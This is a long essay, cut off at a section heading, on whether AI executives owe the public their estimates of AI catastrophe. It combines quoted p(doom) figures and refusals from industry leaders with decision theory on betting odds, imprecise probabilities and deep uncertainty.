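# Whether AI executives' personal estimates of catastrophe mean enough to be owed to the public

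## What executives say when asked for the odds

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of the people who run these companies think such systems could one day cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Since at least 2023, journalists and podcast hosts have asked these executives how likely they think that is, but they word the question differently. A reporter for the celebrity news site TMZ asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, about the probability that AI destroys all of human civilization. Jim VandeHei, who runs the news company Axios, asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his "(p)doom number".

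Some executives answer with a figure or a range. Others say only that the chance is "very low" or "not zero", on the ground that nobody can say more. If they are right, any figure would be arbitrary, and the public could hardly have a claim to it. But if they are wrong, or only partly right, they are withholding their estimate of how likely the technology they are building is to kill everyone.

### What the question asks for

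P(doom), short for "probability of doom," is the insiders' label for their best guess at how likely AI is to bring about an existential catastrophe, according to Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Scribner adds that some people use "doom" to mean literal human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a future in which humans have lost control over society. Somebody could consistently give 3% for extinction and 30% for loss of control, and either figure might be published as that person's p(doom). Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* advises caution in comparing the estimates it lists because their definitions, time horizons and conditions vary.

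An executive's estimate of the odds of catastrophe is a personal probability, which philosophers also call a credence, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a claim. An insurer can put a house's chance of burning down this year at one in a thousand based on the frequency of past house fires. No such frequency is available for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a count of civilizations that built superhuman AI and how many survived.

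Personal probabilities can still be good or bad, and one test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about a fifth of the days when she gave a 20% chance of rain. The test needs many forecasts, so it cannot show whether 20% was right for one particular day. Forecasts of extinction have another problem, since nobody would be alive to check one that came true.

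Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the right model, the relevant past cases or the probabilities. Gamblers at a fair roulette wheel do not know where the ball will land, but they all know the odds. Experts on AI disagree about the odds of doom by orders of magnitude. Scribner reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put them at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of the company AMI Labs, calls any guess a wild one and gives no number, but says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

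### Numbers and ranges

Amodei has given figures more than once, and he described the outcome differently each time. In July 2023 an interviewer asked him whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. He guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Fortune, 2023). He did not say how badly it might go wrong.

The range people now usually quote, 10% to 25%, dates from October 2023. Amodei was the guest on *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), a 6 October episode of the investor podcast The Logan Bartlett Show with a chapter on the "Probability of AI Catastrophe". Eleven days later, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted his words as the "chance that something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That outcome includes extinction but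 also a collapse that most people survive, so the range doesn't show how likely Amodei thought it was that everyone would die. The quotation also gives no time period, so it could mean a 10% chance over ten years or over a century, which would call for rather different degrees of alarm.

Amodei's next well-known answer came on 17 September 2025, on stage at an Axios conference in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he told VandeHei that he really hated the term p(doom), and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. He was probably splitting the future roughly in two, so the 25% shouldn't be treated as his estimate for one well-defined event.

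Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and reporters have supplied their own accounts of what that means. The Axios write-up defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which invites readers to take the 25% as the odds of extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called it the chance of a "society-ending disaster". Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, added in brackets that what might go badly was "our existence". Amodei may have meant any of these, but his words would fit a permanent dictatorship equally well.

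His two best-known answers have also started to run together. Axios mentioned in its 2025 report that he had given 25% in the past, although the earlier answer was a range with 25% at its upper end. The JLW Newsletter (2026) seems to have made the reverse mistake: it has Amodei telling Bartlett of a 10 to 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which is the wording of 2025 attached to the range of 2023. These are small slips. But somebody who wants to know whether Amodei grew more worried between 2023 and 2025 cannot find out from the two figures, because he gave them for different outcomes, and the slips hide that. (Amodei himself has since objected to single overall numbers.)

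Elon Musk, whose companies include the maker of the Grok models, is the other executive to whom the press regularly attributes a figure, though the record is thinner. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, writes that Musk's p(doom) has hovered between 10% and 20%. Axios reports "as high as 20%", and Scribner reports around 20%. All three are presumably describing the same opinion, but none gives the question Musk was answering or the outcome he meant. Axios also quotes him from July 2025, after the release of Grok 4, when he said that AI would most likely turn out well and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, since "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

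Some people who estimate the odds of catastrophe don't think their numbers are reliable. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, who does not run an AI company, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, and Royle describes his estimate as one of human extinction within three decades. Yet Scribner reports that in August 2026 Hinton said on CNN that anyone who puts a probability on such a thing "is really just making a wild guess". He counts his own estimate as a guess too. An executive who declines to give a figure because it would be a guess may therefore agree with Hinton about how much such figures are worth, but disagree about whether to share them.

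### Words in place of numbers

On 30 July 2026, a TMZ reporter on Capitol Hill asked Altman for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he called the odds "very low" but would not give a number or even a range, though the reporter kept trying. He explained that anyone willing to put an exact number on doomsday must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

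That is a reason not to give an exact number, but it is not obviously a reason to withhold a range, and he refused that too. "Very low" is already a kind of estimate, because someone with no idea of the odds could not call them low.

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer and earlier its first chief operating officer, did not give a number. In 2023 she, Altman and Amodei had signed a public statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. When Royle asked her in August 2026 how likely she thought that outcome was, she said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be "just me guessing", which she put down to being an engineer. She also said that it would be irresponsible of people in her position not to talk about existential risk. She was similarly cautious about good outcomes. When Royle brought up Musk's prediction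 that money will not matter by 2036, she answered that nobody can really predict what a future state looks like. This consistency makes her easier to believe than an executive who found doom impossible to forecast but abundance easy.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives the fullest reasons for declining to name a number. He had already declined on the podcast *Hard Fork*. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* paraphrases him as pointing out there that Hinton and LeCun disagree, which he took as a sign that nobody knows. He called it nonsense to put a probability on the risk, but insisted that the risk was non-zero and deserved careful research. He said more in *Demis Hassabis*, the Lex Fridman Podcast episode of 23 July 2025. Fridman asked him for the probability that human civilization destroys itself, and called his own question ridiculous. Fridman did not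 mention AI, but Hassabis took the question to be about it.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis says he has no p(doom) number because one would "imply a level of precision that is not there", and that he does not know how other people arrive at theirs. He is unsure what AI will be able to do, how fast it will take off, and how controllable it will be. He says some of the problems may prove easier than people thought and others harder. He does call the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he finds sobering in itself.

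Saying that the risk is probably not negligible commits Hassabis to more than saying that it is not zero. A one-in-a-billion chance is not zero, but most people would neglect it. He is saying that the risk is probably high enough for a sensible person to care about, without saying how high that is. He also suggests that research could partly fix the lack of a number. Since the risks exist but "we can't quite quantify" them, he wants scientists to define them more precisely, and he thinks the effort should be perhaps ten times what it is.

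On 5 June 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sundar Pichai* (2025), Fridman explained the term p(doom), said his own was about 10%, and asked for Pichai's. Pichai never gave a number, as the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* shows and the Argentine newspaper El Cronista correctly reported, so any list that puts him at 10% is using Fridman's estimate.

Pichai answered by describing a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk. He said it is very hard to organize all of humanity, but if p(doom) is high, at some point everyone will want to prevent the catastrophe, and people will make more progress against it. This left him optimistic about the doom scenarios, although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The wording of that last phrase is slightly uncertain. The podcast opens with a clip of the same passage, and the transcript of the clip puts "that doesn't mean I think" before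 the words about the underlying risk, which reverses the meaning. The transcript carries a warning that it may contain errors. The version in the body of the interview is probably right, since Pichai goes straight on to say that he nevertheless has faith in humanity to rise to the moment, and outlets such as Windows Central quoted him that way.

Pichai's mechanism is awkward to cite in favour of saying little, because it works only if people find out that the risk is high. Somebody has to tell them, and the heads of the companies are among the few people they might believe.

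None of these executives, in the quotes the press has published, gave a time frame for their estimate, whether it was a figure or a phrase. The first estimate with a time frame to reach a mass audience from inside a leading company came from a researcher.

### The week the question became public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his central claim that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Coxon put no probability on it. He also made an accusation that bears on every answer above, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he hears the same people express fear in private.

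This is one man's account of conversations nobody else can check. He told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026) on his departure, that he left before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. That removes one motive for exaggeration, but he could still be wrong about what his colleagues believe.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, referring to AI killing all humans. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Hubinger does not run the company and gave the figure as his own, but his statement was more exact than any chief executive's had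 been. He specified the outcome, the period and a lower limit, but not the conditions, such as whether he was assuming that the companies continue at their present pace.

By 10 September, Coxon's post had drawn more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Very little in it was new to people who follow the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been giving similar odds for some time, and that much of the reaction treated Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. The article also explains the shock well. People in a laboratory can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear a safety warning, and almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

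That same week, Altman was asked again, this time whether there was a 10% probability that AI leads to human extinction. He replied that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but he thought the risk serious enough that companies and governments should act as if they could not tolerate it. Whether the figure was 10%, 8% or 6%, he said, everyone involved had an immense responsibility and had to avoid taking any of those risks, which he believed they could do. HotNews' *Ce a răspuns șeful OpenAI, întrebat dacă există o șansă de 10%*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters, relays the exchange, which most likely comes from Altman's hour-long interview with Shontell on Friday 11 September.

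The report gives the end of the decade as the deadline for the 10%. Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The end of the decade was Coxon's phrase, and Coxon had given no odds. Between X and the newspapers, Hubinger's number was attached to Coxon's date, and the resulting claim is much more frightening than anything either man had written.

Altman used 6% and 10% to show that the choice between them makes no difference to what the companies should do, not to say that the risk lies in that range. In July he had suggested that people cannot know the number. In September he still said so, but added in effect that they do not need to know it. His reply leaves open what he would say about 1% or one in a thousand. It also leaves open whether he would call 6% "very low", so nobody can tell whether his view changed over the summer.

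### The argument from uncertainty

These refusals can be combined into an argument that the executives are entitled to keep their estimates to themselves. None of them has made the full argument, and none claims outright in the interviews above that the public has no right to an answer, but Hassabis, Ibrahim and Altman make most of its points. The full argument is as follows.

1. The uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is deep.
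2. So an individual's personal probability of that catastrophe is arbitrary or unreliable.
3. So an executive who publishes such a probability misleads the public.
4. Nobody owes the public a misleading statement.

If all four hold, no executive owes the public a p(doom).

Few people on the record dispute that the uncertainty is deep, but they disagree about what follows from it. Hassabis lists the unknowns, Scribner writes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and Hinton gives his own odds while agreeing that the figures are wild guesses.

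The claim that deep uncertainty makes a personal probability worthless combines two complaints. One is that the number is arbitrary, meaning that the evidence supports it no more than its rivals, so a speaker who says 10% could just as reasonably have said 2% or 40%. Ibrahim's remark about guessing points this way. The other is that the number is unreliable, meaning that there may be real reasons behind it, but people who produce such numbers have not shown that they tend to be right. Altman's joke about better statisticians is closer to this second complaint. The difference matters later in the argument because an executive with an arbitrary number has nothing to report, whereas an unreliable number is still a report of something, with a large margin of error.

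Either complaint also rules out more than the people who make it may want. If nobody can say whether the probability is 2% or 40%, nobody can say that it is "very low", and "probably non-negligible" looks doubtful too. Of the answers above, only Ibrahim's "not zero" is compatible with that much uncertainty.

The claim that publishing an estimate misleads people can be an objection to the number itself or to how the public will interpret it. Hassabis worries that a figure such as 15% looks like a measurement when nothing was measured. The reaction to Hubinger's post suggests the other worry, that a speaker can give a careful, honest figure to express mostly that he does not know, and millions of people will interpret it as they would the failure rate of an aircraft. A speaker could perhaps fix the first problem by giving a range and saying how little confidence he has in it, but the second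 depends on what listeners do with whatever he says.

The last premise, about duty, is hard to fault as a general principle. A doctor who has no idea how long her patient will live does not owe him a date, since any date would mislead him. But the principle covers only misleading statements, so it does not settle whether she owes it to him to say that the illness is serious, why she thinks so, and that she cannot tell how serious it is.

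## Whether deep uncertainty leaves any probability to report

An executive who calls any figure arbitrary may mean that he has no opinion to report, or that he has one but the evidence supports it no better than a very different estimate. The standard theory of personal probability provides a good answer to the first concern, but is much less useful to an executive who has an opinion and cannot say why it should be 10% rather than 2% or 40%.

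### Opinions as betting odds

In the 1920s and 1930s, the English philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti each worked out how to infer a person's probability from the bets she would accept. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If she would be equally willing to buy or sell it for $30, her probability of rain is 30%. She can name that price without knowing how often it rains or having a model of the atmosphere.

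Some combinations of prices guarantee a loss. Suppose she would also pay $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $110, and exactly one of them will pay $100, so she loses $10 whatever the weather. This happens because her probabilities, 30% and 80%, add up to more than 100%. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that a person's bets are coherent if and only if her probabilities obey the usual rules for adding probabilities, a result that *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes as their fundamental theorem. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that money measures what people care about. He began with preferences among actions and showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if she had a probability for every event and a value for every outcome, and always chose the action with the highest average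 value.

A one-off event can have a personal probability even though nobody has a frequency for it. But coherence is a weak requirement. Someone who gives catastrophe a 2% chance and its absence 98% is coherent, and so is someone who gives them 40% and 60%. A bookmaker could not guarantee a profit against either. On this theory, the number describes the speaker's degree of belief, which may be a poor response to the evidence.

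### A bet that nobody could settle

Betting also fails to measure the probability of human extinction, the outcome journalists ask about. A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worthless to an executive whether he thinks extinction 50% likely or impossible, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect. If the ticket instead pays $100 if humanity survives, he should pay nearly $100 for it however worried he is, because he loses his stake only in a world where he has no use for money. Read as probabilities, these prices would put everyone's p(doom) at about zero. Economists call the general problem state-dependent utility, meaning that the same prize is worth more in some outcomes than in others.

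One partial remedy is to pay the pessimist in advance. An optimist gives him $100 today, and he repays $125 in 2036 if humanity is still around. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who puts the chance of survival at 80% expects to break even, since 80% of $125 is $100. But interest over ten years matters a good deal, and so does the chance that he goes bankrupt. He might also accept simply because he needs a loan.

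A comparison with an urn avoids the payout. An interviewer can ask someone whether AI is more likely to kill everyone by 2050 than a blind draw is to produce a red ball from an urn where ten of the 100 balls are red. If they pick AI, the interviewer asks again with more red balls, and if they pick the urn, with fewer, until neither seems more likely than the other.

Economists have a related formal method that combines uncertain events with lotteries whose odds are known. But in HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach*, the lottery takes place only after the state of the world is determined, so it is useless if everyone in that state is dead. The question has to compare the likelihoods directly or put the same disaster on both sides. Suppose a machine unrelated to AI will kill everyone with a probability of exactly 10%. An executive can remove either that danger or the danger from AI,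 but not both, and he can remove the AI danger without giving up the technology. Human survival is at stake either way, so how highly he values it doesn't affect his choice. He should remove the AI danger if he thinks it is above 10%. Varying the machine's probability until he is indifferent between the two would reveal his own estimate.

These choices are hypothetical, so an executive could misreport them without losing anything. The questions might also create a belief instead of revealing an existing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan's objection that someone who names 0.8 because he has to name something may have no reason to choose 0.8.

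The remedy is to accept "I can't say" as an answer and then add another red ball. Kaplan distinguished being indifferent between two options from being undecided. An eleventh red ball should lead someone who is indifferent at ten to choose the urn, but someone who is undecided at ten may still be undecided at eleven, and perhaps at 25. The numbers of red balls at which she becomes able to choose roughly mark the ends of a range of probabilities. Someone who has said that the odds of doom are "very low", as Altman did, would presumably have no trouble choosing the urn when half its balls are red.

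### When nobody knows the odds

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer that covers thousands of houses faces risk. The founder of an unusual business faces uncertainty, as does anyone who tries to foresee the effects of superhuman AI. Knight thought that a businessman facing uncertainty still forms the best estimate he can and often has a view of how likely it is to be right, which is roughly what an executive reports by giving a hedged number.

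John Maynard Keynes went further, arguing in the same year that no exercise of practical judgment could put a numerical value on the probability of every argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. In 1937 he wrote that there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability about such matters as the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote. His next sentence, which the website Calculemus reproduces, gives less support to people who want to withhold an estimate. Keynes observed that practical men have to act anyway, and that they then behave exactly as if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability and added up the results.

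Keynes also said that a bare probability leaves out the "weight" of the evidence behind a claim. New evidence can raise or lower the claim's probability, but in his view it always adds weight. For example, a person who has never seen a particular coin tossed may put the chance of heads at 50% because nothing favours either side, but the same estimate has more weight if it comes from someone who has seen the coin land heads on about half of a hundred tosses.

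In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a problem in which many people seem to care whether they know the odds of a bet. An urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, yet they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "blue or yellow".

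If a person assigns the three colours probabilities *r*, *b* and *y* and chooses whichever bet she thinks is more likely to win, her first choice means that *r* > *b*. Her second means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No numbers satisfy both, so her bets do not reveal a single probability for blue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiments in which this pattern was rarer than economists usually suppose. It also describes a rival explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who think that people suspect the other party of having rigged the unknown odds, as they might if a stranger offered them a bet. Even if the choices are rational, the people who make them know that the probability of blue can't be more than two-thirds. An executive could be as uncertain about AI as these people are about the marbles and still have a limit of that sort to report.

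John Kay and Mervyn King are more critical of numerical probabilities in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, President Obama's advisers gave him probabilities, from under 50% to 95%, that bin Laden was there. Kay and King think these figures did little to help him decide. They recommend asking what is going on, building a coherent account of it, and looking for plans that would still work if the account is wrong. Their deeper objection is that people often can't list all the possible outcomes, and so can't divide probability among them.

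That objection is weaker for extinction than for most of the future, because the outcome is easy to state even though nobody can list all the ways AI might kill everyone. Leaving out routes that nobody has thought of will make an estimate worse, perhaps much worse, and a careful speaker would say so. Even if the objection holds, Kay and King would have an executive give a fuller account of the danger, which "I'd just be guessing" does not provide.

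### Ranges, and a quarrel about them

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how confident a bystander should be that the next object will be more toothpaste. She might say 18%, 54% or 91%. Her evidence doesn't seem to favor any of these numbers over the others, so thinking faster wouldn't help her. Many philosophers conclude that she should have an imprecise credence, such as 10% to 80%.

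The usual way to model this is with a set of probability functions instead of one. It helps to think of a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion that the evidence permits. Where they all agree, the person has a definite view, and where they disagree, she has a range. (The philosopher James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, credits the image of the committee to Elga, who attacks them.)

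Joyce's case rests on the difference in weight that Keynes described, which can't be seen from a single figure of 50%. A set of probabilities can show it, with only 50% in the set for a fair coin and everything from 0% to 100% for an unfamiliar one. On Joyce's view, which Elga quotes at length, the range is the right response to unspecific evidence rather than a concession to human weakness, and anyone who gave a precise number would be claiming support that the evidence doesn't give. Elga also quotes Isaac Levi, who wrote, much as the executives do, that on some evidence a definite numerical judgment would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". But Levi was recommending an indeterminate probability judgment, which he said a person could reach through clear and cool thought.

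Elga's reply concerns action. Suppose someone gives a claim *H* a probability range of 10% to 80%, and is offered two bets on *H* in quick succession. She knows in advance that she will be offered both and will learn nothing in between.

- Bet A: she loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false.

If she takes both, she gains $5 for certain, so refusing both looks irrational. Anybody with a precise probability would accept at least one, because Bet A is attractive to anyone below 60% and Bet B to anyone above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions. But a range of 10% to 80% extends below 40% and above 60%. It is natural to say that each bet is optional for someone with that range, and in that case she may refuse one and then the other.

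Elga considers several solutions and rejects them all. The bettor could use the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she would value a $100 ticket on *H* at exactly $45, and it's hard to see why an exact price is acceptable if an exact probability wasn't. She could narrow her range to 60% to 80% after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet gives her no evidence about *H*, just as putting on a raincoat gives her no evidence of rain. Or she could plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga answers that if she cares only about money, the earlier refusal shouldn't matter, because Bet B offers her the same money whether or not Bet A came before it.

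Chandler defends ranges in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, arguing that Elga hasn't ruled out every decision rule for imprecise beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga conceded in an erratum that one kind of rule does forbid refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think that his assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. It also seems odd to infer what someone ought to believe about a jellyfish owner's bag from how awkward a range makes betting. The bets show that ranges have a drawback, but they probably don't show that using ranges is irrational.

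Neither view gives an executive much reason to stay silent, since he should have a range he can state if Joyce is right and a precise number if Elga is. Elga allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different precise numbers, so the arbitrariness remains, but on his view it is a poor reason for having no number.

A range of probabilities could be too wide to be informative. Someone who is completely ignorant would have a range from 0% to 100%, and no evidence short of a proof would narrow it. Suppose researchers find evidence that is four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, so a range of 2% to 40% becomes roughly 8% to 73%. The range from 0% to 100% doesn't change, because every probability in it is the result of updating some probability in the same range. Philosophers call this belief inertia.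 It makes complete ignorance an unlikely description of Hassabis, who hopes that research will help scientists quantify the risks.

### The same 50%, before and after ten heads

Philosophers who prefer precise probabilities can represent thin evidence another way, by asking how far new evidence would move a probability. Brian Skyrms calls this resilience. For example, two people might both say that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, though one has never seen the coin and the other has seen it land heads 999 times and tails 999 times.

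A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* can represent what each believes about the coin's long-run share of heads. It gives a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) that the next toss lands heads. Each head adds one to *a*, and each tail adds one to *b*. The newcomer has Beta(1, 1), under which every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The veteran has Beta(1000, 1000), which a newcomer would also have after those 1,998 tosses.

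Now they both watch the coin land heads ten times in a row.

| | Newcomer, Beta(1, 1) | Veteran, Beta(1000, 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads at the start | 1/2 = 50% | 1000/2000 = 50% |
| Chance of heads after ten heads | 11/12, about 92% | 1010/2010, about 50.2% |
| Probability given beforehand to ten heads in a row | 1/11, about 9% | about 0.1% |

They disagreed before the first toss, as the last row shows, but a question about a single toss couldn't reveal it. The disagreement also matters in practice. Suppose someone sells tickets for 50 cents that pay $1 if the buyer's chosen side comes up. Neither person expects to gain by buying one now. If they can watch one toss first, the newcomer will put the chance of whichever side came up at two-thirds, and so expects to make about 17 cents on a ticket for the next toss. The veteran expects to make only about a fortieth of a cent, and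 so has almost no reason to wait for the evidence.

An executive who says 10% might have an estimate that hardly any plausible result would change, or one that next month's safety tests could triple. The case for waiting for more evidence depends heavily on how easily his estimate could change. He can make this clear by hedging the number, as in "about 10%, but one bad result could take me to 30%". AI catastrophe isn't a repeatable event like a coin toss, so nobody can describe his belief with a neat Beta distribution, but he can still say what would change his mind and by how much.

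The blogger Scott Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of knowledge behind it. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he gives 50% to heads on a fair coin, to heads on a coin with a bias in an unknown direction, and to one half of the outcomes of a process he can't identify. Similarly, a philosopher who has spent a lifetime on the existence of God and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds can both say "I'm not sure", and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into the answer can ask.

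Giving an estimate without its qualifications works in conversation, where the listener can ask about them. The public can't easily question the head of an AI company, and most people will see his estimate in a headline, so the qualifications need to come with it.

### What "just a guess" can mean

Ibrahim's phrase "just me guessing" fits at least three states of mind, and they don't excuse the same thing.

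An executive may have no belief about how likely AI catastrophe is, just as most people have none about the price of copper in 2060. That would excuse him from giving a probability, since he would have to invent one, but it would also rule out calling the risk "very low". He couldn't say whether catastrophe was more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn where one ball in 100 is red, or from one where 99 are. It's hard to believe this of someone who has thought about the danger for years and employs people to reduce it, but if it were true, the public would surely be interested to know.

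Alexander's post argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd are showing that they do know things, for instance that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode that answers his five arguments in turn, calls his use of 50% insane. The number is a problem because it depends on how the possible futures are divided. A person who divides them into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gets 50% for catastrophe. If she divides them into extinction, collapse, permanent dictatorship and a good outcome, and treats all four alike, she gets 75% for the three bad ones together, though she knows no more than before. But Alexander can give up the 50% and keep his main point, because executives do know something about the risk.

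Or a speaker's belief may be a range. He may be sure, say, that the probability is between one in a thousand and a half, but find no figure in between better than another. Picking 10% would then be arbitrary in the sense that worried Levi, but giving the range would not. Someone might object that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single figure, since he could have said 48% instead of a half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious objection, because answering it with a range of ranges would raise the same objection again, without end. It gives the practical answer that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires. An executive usually need only add "roughly" to the range.

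Finally, a speaker may have a fairly precise belief that could easily change. He may sincerely say 10% today but know that a good argument might move him to 25%. That gives him good reason to avoid sounding confident but much less reason to keep quiet, because he can give the figure and say that it may change within a week.

An executive may also never have worked out what he thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having a belief from being able to discover it by introspection. An executive could sincerely say that he has no number and still turn out to have a range after ten minutes of comparisons with the urn.

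Of these, only the absence of any belief would excuse silence about the odds, and it is the least plausible description of the people concerned. Critics of personal probabilities offer little alternative excuse. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes making decisions without weighing outcomes by their probabilities. People instead propose ideas, criticize them, and choose the action that best survives criticism. An executive could consistently prefer that method, but it requires him to open his reasons to criticism by others. William Briggs, replying to Alexander in *Probability Is Not Frequentist, Nor Math, Nor Real, Nor Subjective*, rejects the view that only frequencies count as probabilities. He recalls asking a defender of that view what one-off events are, if they are uncertain but have no probability, and getting no answer.

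### What the decision to build reveals

The executives' decision to build the technology offers a quicker argument that they have probabilities. Calculemus quotes the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who held that people's conscious actions reflect their beliefs and nothing else. If he is right, anyone who decides to build has acted as if the probability of catastrophe were below some level.

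But actions also depend on what people want. Suppose an executive counts a good outcome as a gain of 1 and a catastrophe as a loss of 9, compared with not building. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, building is worthwhile on average when 1 − *p* is greater than 9*p*, that is, when *p* is below 10%. The threshold rises to 25% if he counts the loss as 3, and falls to 0.1% if he counts it as 999. An observer who knows only that he builds therefore can't tell whether he thinks catastrophe is very unlikely or counts it as a smaller loss.

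An executive may also be comparing building with letting his rivals build without him, rather than with nobody building. He might think the probability of catastrophe is 20% if he stays out and 18% if he takes part. That would give him a reason to build, and he would have the same reason if the figures were 92% and 90%. His decision would therefore show that he thinks taking part lowers the risk, but not how high he thinks the risk is.

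If the executive has a range of probabilities, the inference from his decision to build depends on his decision rule. Suppose his range is 2% to 40%, and building is worthwhile only below 10%. A permissive rule allows any action that is best under at least one probability in the range. Building is better at 2%, so this rule allows it. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a more cautious rule, which Elga also discusses, of choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. At 40%, building has an expected value of 0.6 − 3.6, or −3, against 0 for not building, so a cautious executive would not build. An observer who sees an executive build can therefore infer that the top of his range is below 10% if he is cautious, but only that the bottom is below 10% if he is permissive.

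Some people act without any belief about how likely catastrophe is. Keynes's practical men couldn't calculate the probabilities, so they behaved as if they had. An executive might be building AI for the money, because he enjoys the work, or because he started years ago and has never seriously considered stopping.

An executive's decision to build AI therefore can't substitute for a stated probability, but it does make it harder for him to claim that he has no belief to report. If he has considered the danger, cares whether people survive, and goes ahead, he must think either that the danger is small enough to accept or that staying out would do little to reduce it. He can say which he believes without giving a number.

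## Whether the estimates are reliable

An executive may have an estimate of the odds and still doubt that it is useful to anyone else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for that doubt in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to guide governments, and that the numbers mislead people by looking more solid than they are. In October 2026, when p(doom) was widely in the news, they reissued the essay on Normal Tech and wrote in a preface that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

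### Past cases, models and judgment

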